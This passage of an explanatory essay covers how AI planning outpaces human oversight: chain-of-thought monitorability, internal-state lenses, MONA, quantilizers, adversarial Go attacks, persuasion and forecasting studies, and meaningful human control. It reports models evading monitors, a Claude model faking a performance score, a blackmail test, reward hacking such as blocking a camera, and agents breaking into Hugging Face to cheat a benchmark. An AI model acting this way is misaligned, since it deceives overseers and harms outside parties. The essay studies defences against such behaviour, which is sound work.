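Six months later the company released GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and its other tests suggested that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But if a model behaves better while being harder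 to monitor, developers have less evidence to confirm the good behaviour.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because competitors might take the technique further until people could not read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

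OpenAI researchers found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) that models can do more without a chain of thought if they are better at predicting text or if their architecture is changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor. For example, Inc. Russia reports that models with more control were not always better at evading monitors. The researchers still expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable, partly because developers are trying to make them better at predicting text.

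Later results are similar. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's successor is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening in AISI's tests of unreleased models.

Training may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. This stage uses no monitor, so it doesn't reward the model for fooling one. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after earlier training, such as training to write less or to get past a monitor. Those were test cases, and the method has not yet been shown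 to work on a model like Astra.

### Reading a model's internal states

If a model's reasoning no longer appears in its text, people can try to read it from the activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a tool for this, the Jacobian lens. It lists the words that the activations at a given layer make the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

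To build the lens, the researchers measured how a small change in a layer's activations (h) would change the last layer's activations, for the current token and all later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts, which removed most of what was peculiar to any one text. The average is a table of numbers, J. The lens multiplies h by J, then turns the result into words the same way the model turns its final activations into words.

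Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave a Claude model the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8 without writing "spider", but the lens showed "spider" partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced the activation pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6, which showed that the lens had found a step in the calculation rather than just an associated word.

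The patterns that the lens reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed these patterns, the model still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. This is encouraging for oversight, because planning requires multi-step reasoning.

The lens has also revealed things that models did not write. In a pre-release test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes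 threatened blackmail. Some of its good behaviour may therefore have depended on recognising the test, which its actions and answers would not have shown.

A list of words still falls far short of explaining a plan. While Sonnet 4.5 read the emails in the blackmail test, the lens also showed "leverage" and "blackmail", although the unaltered model never blackmailed anyone. A monitor that flagged those words could not distinguish a model planning blackmail from one that had only noticed the opportunity. The lens mostly finds ideas that correspond to a single token, and its readings are largely meaningless in about the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete.

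A lens that describes a system's reasoning in words may be least useful for plans that nobody can understand. A lens built from tenth-century words might have shown "cold" and "wind" for an air conditioner, which would not have told someone from that time how it worked. A plan based on an idea that people have no word for would probably produce a similarly unhelpful list.

Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an openly available model, so outsiders can check the basic technique. They need a company's permission to check it on that company's private models. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire, a firm that specialises in reading models' internal states, analyse its models. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but argues their access falls short of what OpenAI had promised.

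### What it costs to keep reasoning readable

Reading a model's reasoning takes computing power but does not limit what the model can do. OpenAI says it monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, and that this takes significant computing power. Reading internal states similarly takes computing power, and developers would have to avoid training a model to produce harmless-looking readings, since it could presumably learn to hide things from the lens too.

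Keeping the reasoning in text can have drawbacks. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, and long reasoning makes users wait. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers could also return to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became less readable during training, or decide against a new architecture. Either choice might result in a less capable model.

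OpenAI's decisions so far suggest that developers are more willing to pay for monitors than to give up a better model. OpenAI called preserving readable reasoning a core goal of its research, but released Astra even though its tests showed a decline. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. Kokotajlo's proposed standard would address Vinge's worry about competition, because a company that kept its models' reasoning readable would no longer fall behind rivals that didn't.

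### MONA: rewarding steps that a judge can see the point of

Anna's developers could instead change how her agent learns to plan. Suppose the agent has two possible first steps. It can put her on the waiting list, which gets her a place one time in five, or it can offer to tidy up the studio's class list, which would let it replace a stranger's name with hers in the second step. A place in the class earns the agent a reward of 1.

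Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. The total is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ is the reward after the next step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is close to 1, offering to tidy the list is worth almost 1 and joining the waiting list is worth about 0.2. Training therefore makes the offer more likely, even though it achieves nothing by itself.

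Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It changes the training as follows:

1. The agent takes one step, such as offering to tidy the class list.
2. A judge, who may be a person or another model, estimates how much the step would help with the task. The judge does not see what it leads to.
3. Training rewards the step with the judge's score plus any immediate reward.
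4. Nothing that happens later changes the reward for that step.

The judge might give joining the waiting list a score of 0.2. If the judge cannot see how tidying the studio's list would get Anna a place, that step gets 0, and the agent learns to join the waiting list. The judge does not need to suspect a scheme, because a first step that looks pointless earns nothing.

The judge still has to catch harm that takes only one step. If the agent could already edit the class list, a careless judge would reward it for replacing a stranger's name with Anna's, because that would get her a place. The whole scheme could also fit inside one step if that step covered everything from opening the booking page to confirming the place, so developers have to choose steps small enough for the judge to assess. Under MONA, the agent still has a reason to make its steps look good, and the method does not rule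 out schemes that a model learned elsewhere.

The judge only has to see that a step is useful, even if she could not have thought of the plan herself, so an agent trained this way could still surprise her with a plan like the stream through the tenth-century living room. It would be unlikely to learn to build the air conditioner, because she would not see how the first pipe was useful. MONA therefore aims to prevent strong cognitive uncontainability while allowing some of the weaker kind.

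### What happened in the experiments

In the loan experiment, a model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model could without using nationality. Changing the nationality on an application did not affect its performance. Both training methods used the same monitor and rewards, but only ordinary training let the reward for the final decision shape the rewritten application.

In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. An automated grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it got a lower score during training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve,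 and this instruction may have affected the results.

The third experiment used a small grid containing two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step. The camera was supposed to end the game after the first box. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in. The second box raised its score as long as it took fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

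The researchers also made the judge's estimates less accurate. The agent then needed to learn from rewards further ahead to do the task well, but planning too far ahead brought back the camera trick. Even with very inaccurate estimates, the researchers could find a middle setting that worked.

MONA failed when the judge's score depended on results. In a version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and scored the application by how good the copy's decision was. The model being trained learned to signal nationality to the copy. Scoring steps this way would restore the incentive that MONA is meant to remove, but developers might be tempted to do it because results are easier to collect than opinions.

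These experiments support the basic idea, but two involved only two steps, and the third was a toy experiment. None shows how well a judge could assess the thousands of steps in a long software project.

### The price of approval

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaGo would have struggled to learn Move 37 under MONA. A human judge in 2016 would probably have thought the move was a mistake, and MONA would not have rewarded it for the win that followed. Go professionals who have since studied Go programs might approve the same move, so the limit can shift as people learn, although they could not learn from a move that no system had been allowed to discover.

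The judge could get help from a research team or from a prediction market, in which traders bet on whether a step will succeed. A better-informed judge would allow more good plans but might also let bad ones back in. In the loan experiment, a trader who noticed the hidden signal could correctly bet that the decision would score well without mentioning the signal.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025 because developers could still notice and fix most specification gaming. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents spent days trying to make a benchmark's scoring program accept their cheats, and people discovered this only after the break-in at Hugging Face. The case for using MONA despite some loss of performance is therefore stronger than it was.

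Developers may still be reluctant to use MONA, because a model trained with it will usually score lower on the measure they track, and they cannot see the harm it avoids. A company comparing two coding agents on a benchmark would tend to choose the one trained in the ordinary way. MONA is more useful for tasks such as the studio owner's five-year plan, where a high score is weak evidence of a good result, than for tasks where a proof checker can confirm the result.

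### Quantilizers: choosing among good ordinary actions

The next method limits a plan's risk without requiring anyone to understand the plan. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, even if that causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, called a quantilizer, does not look for the best action.

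A quantilizer starts with the actions people ordinarily take in a situation and how often they take each one. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best fraction q, and chooses among those at random, with more common actions more likely to be chosen. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1% of ordinary actions.

This puts a ceiling on expected harm. If people take an action with probability p, a quantilizer takes it with probability at most p/q, because it discards the rest and scales up what remains. Best-of-n sampling has the same ceiling when n = 1/q. Multiplying each action's probability by its harm and adding up the results gives

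expected harm ≤ (1/q) × ordinary expected harm,

as long as no action has negative harm that could cancel out the rest. If an ordinary action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster and q is 0.01, the chance rises to at most 100 in a million, or one in 10,000. Nobody needs to know which actions are dangerous.

Anna's journey to Lisbon shows what this costs, if we take the journeys her agent could find as the ordinary range. One in 500 of those journeys was objectionable and cost less than £90, and the fares for the rest were spread evenly between £90 and £400.

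| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of a journey Anna would refuse | Average price of an acceptable journey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any journey) | 0.2% | £245 |
| 0.1 | 2% | £105 |
| 0.01 | 20% | £91 |
| 0.002 | 100% | None left |

In this example, the risk is always at its upper limit, because every journey Anna would refuse is cheaper than every journey she would accept. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 saves her £14 but makes a bad journey ten times as likely. Taking the cheapest of ten journeys has about the same 2% risk as q = 0.1, but costs £118 on average.

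The ceiling applies only to a single choice. An agent that made 10,000 independent choices, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, would probably cause at least one disaster. If an agent used q = 0.01 at each step of a 20-step plan, the ceiling for the whole plan would be 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, times the ordinary harm, which is too high to offer any protection. Developers could avoid this by having the agent choose among whole plans, but they would then need to know how often people follow each plan.

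Ordinary actions must also be safe when a machine takes them. One investor who sells a share does little harm, but a million copies of an agent selling the same stock at once could cause the crash that Taylor's method was meant to prevent.

Quantilizers are poor at finding exceptional plans. If a human player had a 1-in-10,000 chance of choosing Move 37, a quantilizer based on human play with q = 0.01 would play it at most 1% of the time, even if it ranked the move first. To choose a one-in-a-billion plan reliably, it would need a q of about one in a billion, which would raise the ceiling on harm a billionfold. Developers might accept this limit for a booking agent, since a booking among the best 1% that people make is good enough for most customers. But they would have little reason to use one to look for a proof that no mathematician has found.

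## How much better planning achieves outside games

A quantilizer based on human play would rarely choose Move 37. How much this limit matters outside games depends on how many such moves exist there, and so does the danger from a planner without the limit. If exceptional plans win in business or politics as they do in Go, a better planner could beat people wherever its goals conflict with theirs. But Go may be a poor guide, because planners elsewhere rarely have fixed rules, a full view of the situation or unlimited practice.

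### A superhuman player with a blind spot

Even in Go, a program that beats everyone in ordinary play can lose to an opponent who knows its weakness. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the Go program that Shin and colleagues used to score professionals' moves. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attack could succeed even when KataGo ran 10 million simulations before each move. One of the researchers, who knew Go well, learned to use the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

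KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, which ran 4,096 simulations per move. The developers added more positions in February 2024. Another retrained attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 simulations per move. The original attack had won more often against a version without this training, so the training helped but did not remove the weakness. People find the shapes in these attacks easy to handle.

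A planner can therefore be superhuman on average and still fail where a person would not. However, the researchers could train their attacker against the Go program KataGo for as long as they liked. People who oppose a better planner outside a game may have no copy to practise on and only one chance.

### Chaos and the length of a forecast

Many systems outside games are chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring their present state grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster knows a drifting balloon's position to within one metre, and the error in her forecast doubles every day. After t days the error is 2ᵗ metres, so it passes one kilometre after log₂(1,000), or about ten, days. If she measures the starting position 1,000 times more precisely, to the millimetre, the error passes one kilometre after about 20 days, which extends her forecast by only ten days. Measuring a million times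 more precisely would extend it by about 20 days, and a billion times by about 30.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue that some skills have a low ceiling, even for a planner with unlimited computing power. Weather simulations become useless after about ten days, after which a guess based on the local climate is more accurate. No instrument is perfectly precise, and quantum effects make some uncertainty unavoidable. Heninger and Johnson accept that people can often predict a chaotic system's averages, though in some systems even the averages change unpredictably. They also point out that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If whole brains do too, which is unknown, a planner might find it harder to manipulate people precisely.

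Even if skill has a ceiling, people could still be far below it. In a LessWrong comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a reader imagined an AI system that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually capable people, each thinking 100 times faster than normal. It could not forecast next month's weather, but it could outdo every existing organisation at many other things.

### Missing facts, slow experiments and hard problems

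A planner also needs facts that may not be written down. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten. Written records can also mislead. One company trained a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, using data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it. The program did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, where a useful warning has to come before the doctor prescribes the antibiotics.

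Experiments can supply missing facts, but thinking faster does not make their results arrive sooner. AlphaZero surpassed people after only hours of practice against itself. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar cycle of trial and improvement, but it took them more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can hurt people. If the owner of Anna's pottery studio wants to know whether students will stay after a price rise, she has to raise the price and wait to see whether they enrol again.

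Some problems remain hard even when a planner has all the facts. Suppose the best method for finding a perfect timetable takes twice as long for every class added. A computer 1,000 times faster could then handle only about ten more classes in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. If OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds up, the time needed to solve some puzzles grows more slowly than this. In practice the limit often matters less than it seems to, since the studio owner would be happy with a timetable almost as good as the best one.

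### Steering instead of predicting

A planner can avoid much of the difficulty chaos causes by correcting its course as it goes. Suppose the balloon has a small propeller, and once a day its operator measures its position to within a metre and moves it back on course. The balloon will never be more than about two metres off, whereas an uncorrected forecast would be off by a kilometre after ten days. Several LessWrong readers made this point in reply to Heninger and Johnson. One wrote that a sensible person would ask a superhuman adviser for plans that do not depend on unpredictable things, rather than ask it to predict those things.

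Heninger's *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that a player who cannot predict the ball's path cannot plan far ahead, which limits how good anyone can get. Players often improve by keeping the ball away from the parts of the table where its path is most chaotic. A reader replied that control usually works this way, because it is foolish to get into situations that take genius to handle.

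Steering works only while the planner can keep observing and acting. Other people can steer too, and with quick enough feedback they can undo a cleverer opponent's work. In the incidents of July 2026, quick feedback helped both the agents and the people overseeing them. OpenAI's agents did not need to forecast weeks ahead, because a computer usually responds to an attempt within seconds and an agent can try again. In AISI's tests, people stopped the runs soon after they noticed unusual traffic.

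### An AI chief executive or an AI adviser

In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman used chaos to argue, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, that people would not lose a contest of strategy with AI. They granted that AI would become far better than people in many fields, but said that people would have AI tools too. To win, an AI system with long-term goals would have to beat people who use AI systems with short-term goals.

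Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge its result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal, such as a company's success over a decade, requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has been carried out. They imagine two companies. In one, a human chief executive takes advice from AI systems that explain how each decision would improve something measurable, such as market share. In the other, an AI chief executive follows a strategy whose only justification is an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, and the board has to trust it blindly.

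Barak and Edelman expect the second company to have little or no advantage, because events far in the future depend on too many unpredictable people. An elaborate plan would fail at the first unexpected reply. They also cite Swedish army tests, in which men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above, though the executives earned three times as much. If processing information were the key to leadership, we would expect the best-paid leaders to have the highest scores. This is weak evidence about AI, because it compares people whose abilities are fairly close and so does not show what a much larger difference would do.

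Long-term planning is also hard to train. If each step of a task has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.6% of 100-step attempts (0.95¹⁰⁰) reach a reward the system can learn from. Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to train powerful systems on short tasks. They argued that such a system would not accept a low score on one task to make later tasks easier, because its training never rewarded that.

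A reader of the essay objected that an AI system needs to find only one long-term strategy that gives it a decisive advantage, so the essay would have to rule out every such strategy. This is a good objection to the essay's confident title. But the system would have to recognise that strategy in advance, and chaos makes that harder.

Barak and Edelman acknowledge another objection, based on chess. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program could consistently beat programs playing alone. There seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. People with AI tools would keep their advantage over AI alone only if strategy outside games stays unlike chess.

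Parts of the argument are out of date. The essay described reinforcement learning's success outside games as very limited, but developers now use it routinely for mathematics and programming. Agents can also complete much longer tasks than they could in 2022, though METR still measures these tasks in hours and the essay is about plans that take years. No human chief executive has yet competed with an AI one over a decade, so the essay's main claim remains untested.

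In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked another company in pursuit of a benchmark score, which is a short-term goal by the essay's definition. Barak and Edelman had acknowledged that systems with short-term goals could carry many risks, but they hoped people could rely on such systems to guard against more ambitious ones. That is harder if the short-term systems may misbehave too.

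### How close people are to the ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Barak and Edelman, arguing that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence, and that people have gained power mainly through knowledge and tools. In their view, AI is another such tool, so AI systems should again be compared with people who use AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

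According to Narayanan and Kapoor, AI beats people so heavily at chess because people calculate slowly, but speed is irrelevant to most real work. They think trained people in many other fields already do about as well as possible, because the remaining errors come from chance. They made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and that it would not outperform them at persuading others to act against their own interests.

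### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman were also sceptical about persuasion, and compared it to trying to talk a dog into giving up a bone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI models against human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026).

In the first three experiments, participants rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with an AI model or a person, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

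The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to experts. One group was selected through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

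| Human persuaders | Shift in participants' views, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The figures for coached debaters come from a second experiment with 43 of the original debaters. For eight hours they used a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

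When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Under the limits, the AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Groups that made more claims persuaded more, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

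A persuader can shift average opinion without knowing how any one person will respond, so the possible chaos in human brains offers little protection against persuasion. The AI also beat the debaters with a method they understood. Hackenburg and colleagues had told it to persuade by giving information, and the debaters could study exactly how it did so, but they still could not match it.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. To keep people persuaded, a planner might have to keep talking to them, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

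In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. On average, people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could not detect either effect.

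These results do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar test with a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly. Persuading someone to give away a pound is also very different from persuading an engineer to hand over a password. All the participants were volunteers talking to strangers by text, and a trusted colleague or someone in the same room might do better than the AI.

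The experiments are harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that speed rarely matters. Typed conversation is an ordinary activity, and human slowness decided the result. They could reply that people couldn't use AI tools during the conversations, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. But a persuader who pasted in an AI's messages would contribute about as little as the human in a modern human-AI chess team.

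### Forecasting tournaments

AI forecasters improved quickly during 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026), a platform where people forecast public events, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, found that AI systems had probably caught up with the best human forecasters. On 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a few months earlier, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of an AI winning that tournament at 15%.

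The leading AI forecasting systems are language models run by software that guides their research. Their main advantage is again speed. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopia's official election results in Amharic. Developers can also give a system only the information that was available before a past event, test its forecast and try again with different instructions. This gives AI forecasters something like the practice games available in Go, so slow feedback from real events limits them less than it limits people.

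The tournaments do not yet show that AI is clearly better than the best people. A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and Telling the Future compares the results to exhibition matches. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not *meaningfully* outperform trained people has therefore not been disproved, though it looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025. Astral Codex Ten considers forecasting a good test of their whole view. If AI levels off near the best human forecasters, people may be close to the best possible performance in other fields too, but they probably are not if AI keeps improving.

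AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* disagrees that the test would show so much. It argues that most forecasting questions are about as chaotic as next month's weather, so AI could stop improving at forecasting and still far surpass people at most other things. Suppose the stronger team in a match has a 60% chance of winning. Forecasters often measure accuracy by the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, while a perfect forecaster who says 60% scores 0.24. Even a superintelligence could not improve on that without information that changes the odds.

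But skill can extend some forecasts by a lot. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study in which the best human forecasters were as good at telling which events would happen 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days. That is a bigger advantage than one would expect if politics were as chaotic as the weather. At least for forecasts of less than a year, it counts against Barak and Edelman's claim that returns to skill fall off quickly.

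Better forecasts can also lose their value once rivals have them. One of Preseen's developers used AI forecasts to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. He told Astral Codex Ten that he could not repeat this growth, because his system had taken most of the easy money and competitors with similar systems had arrived. Better planning may therefore help most when only one side has it.

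Tournament questions also usually ask whether something will happen, while a planner needs to know what would happen if it took a particular action. In about November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions. Experts told Astral Codex Ten for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that the systems were probably still behind the best people. Long-range forecasts are also hard to test. In March, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that most ForecastBench questions with known answers covered the shortest periods, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in the comparison. The owner of the pottery studio would need a conditional, long-range forecast of how her profits in five years would change if she opened three new branches.

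## Whether loss of human control follows

Suppose the owner of the pottery studio gets a plan for her new branches from a system that plans better than she does, and she cannot tell whether the plan is good. She is still in control, because she can ignore the plan and carry on as before. Anyone who argues that people will lose control of systems whose plans they cannot judge has to explain why she would be unable to ignore the plan, or why she would choose not to.

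### Choosing the goal, judging the plan and stopping the action

Anna can control her booking agent by choosing its goal, judging its plan before it acts, and stopping or reversing what it does. Judging the plan takes the most understanding, but without that understanding she will also find it harder to correct the goal and stop the agent safely.

To choose a goal, Anna has to know what she wants but not how to get it, just as a passenger can give a taxi driver an address without knowing the streets. But people often notice what they left out of a goal only when they see a plan for reaching it. After Anna's agent cancelled someone else's booking, she realised that she should have mentioned other people's bookings. If the cancellation had been part of a plan she could not follow, she might never have corrected the instruction.

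A person can judge an AI system's plan without knowing why it works, as long as she knows whether it has effects she would object to. She can sometimes learn enough by using a proof checker, asking a second adviser or looking at the result. If she has no way to find out, she can still refuse the plan, though her competitors may accept plans they cannot check.

To stop an agent, a person has to notice in time that something is wrong and have a switch that works. AISI's staff stopped their tests before they had a full account of what the agents had done. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that stopping has limits. An automatic kill switch works only if someone has specified its triggers in advance, and agents often meet situations nobody foresaw. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible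 action.

Stopping a plan halfway can also cause harm. Suppose Anna's agent has persuaded Bea to give up her place in a Tuesday class for one on Thursday, which Carl will leave once he can move to Monday. If Anna stops the agent before Carl has moved, Bea has no class. Anna could stop the agent without understanding its plan, but she would not know when it was safe to do so. Developers can sometimes prevent this problem. Banking software, for example, either completes a transfer or cancels all of it, so an interruption does not leave the money missing from both accounts.

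People may also be able to control an AI system without reliably getting what they want from it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Its behavior was not hard to understand, and the staff could presumably have unplugged the machine at any time, but the machine did not make the profit it was supposed to make.

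### Meaningful human control

A person can have a working button and still lack the kind of control over a system that would make her responsible for it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) developed this idea for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process, but he has neither the information nor the time to influence it. The paper argues that a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

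Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts, and would behave differently if they were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave the right answers by checking for snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Even consistently good results are therefore not enough for tracking.

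Suppose the hospital's scheduling program produces a new staff rota, patients start going home a day sooner, and nobody can work out why. The rota may have put experienced nurses where they were most useful. Or it may have given the busiest shifts to doctors who discharge patients too early. The results look the same in both cases, but the program tracks the staff's reasons only if it would have avoided the second kind of rota.

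The hospital can test this without understanding the rota. It can count how many patients have to come back, or tell the program that one group needs longer care and see whether the rota changes. Tracking therefore doesn't require anyone to understand how a plan works. But the staff have to think of the right reasons to test, and a system that can detect a test may respond to those reasons only during the test.

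Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or could understand, what it can do and how its use may affect the world. That person must also understand that others may hold them responsible. A person can be responsible for a machine's action because of a decision made much earlier, just as a drunk driver is responsible because he chose to drink before driving.

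This condition applies to the system as a whole, so it does not require anyone to understand each plan. AlphaGo's developers could not immediately explain Move 37, but they knew the program could only place stones on a board. The hospital's program can only assign shifts, but shifts affect patients in ways that nobody has listed. If a system can send messages, spend money and run code, perhaps no one understands the possible effects of using it.

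Even people who understand how a plan works can fail to foresee its effects. The engineers who put chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and air conditioners understood how the gases produced cooling, but scientists took decades to discover that they damage the ozone layer. So a person from the tenth century who learned how an air conditioner works would still not have known whether to approve it.

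Tracing can also fail when the people in an organisation who have the relevant knowledge are not the ones who accept responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, so the tracing condition is not met.

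Meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour. If a commander uses a weapon because he knows it cannot comply with the laws of war, the attack is a crime, but he still meets both conditions for control.

### Doctors, pilots and the people who check them

Patients rely on surgeons, and passengers on pilots, often without understanding their decisions. If such reliance can be reasonable, people might rely on an AI system in the same way.

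The usual reply is that other people can understand and check the experts. A second surgeon can look at the scans, and investigators can study a crash. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note, even the pilot depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. Nobody can do this checking for the patient or passenger if the plan is too hard for anyone to understand.

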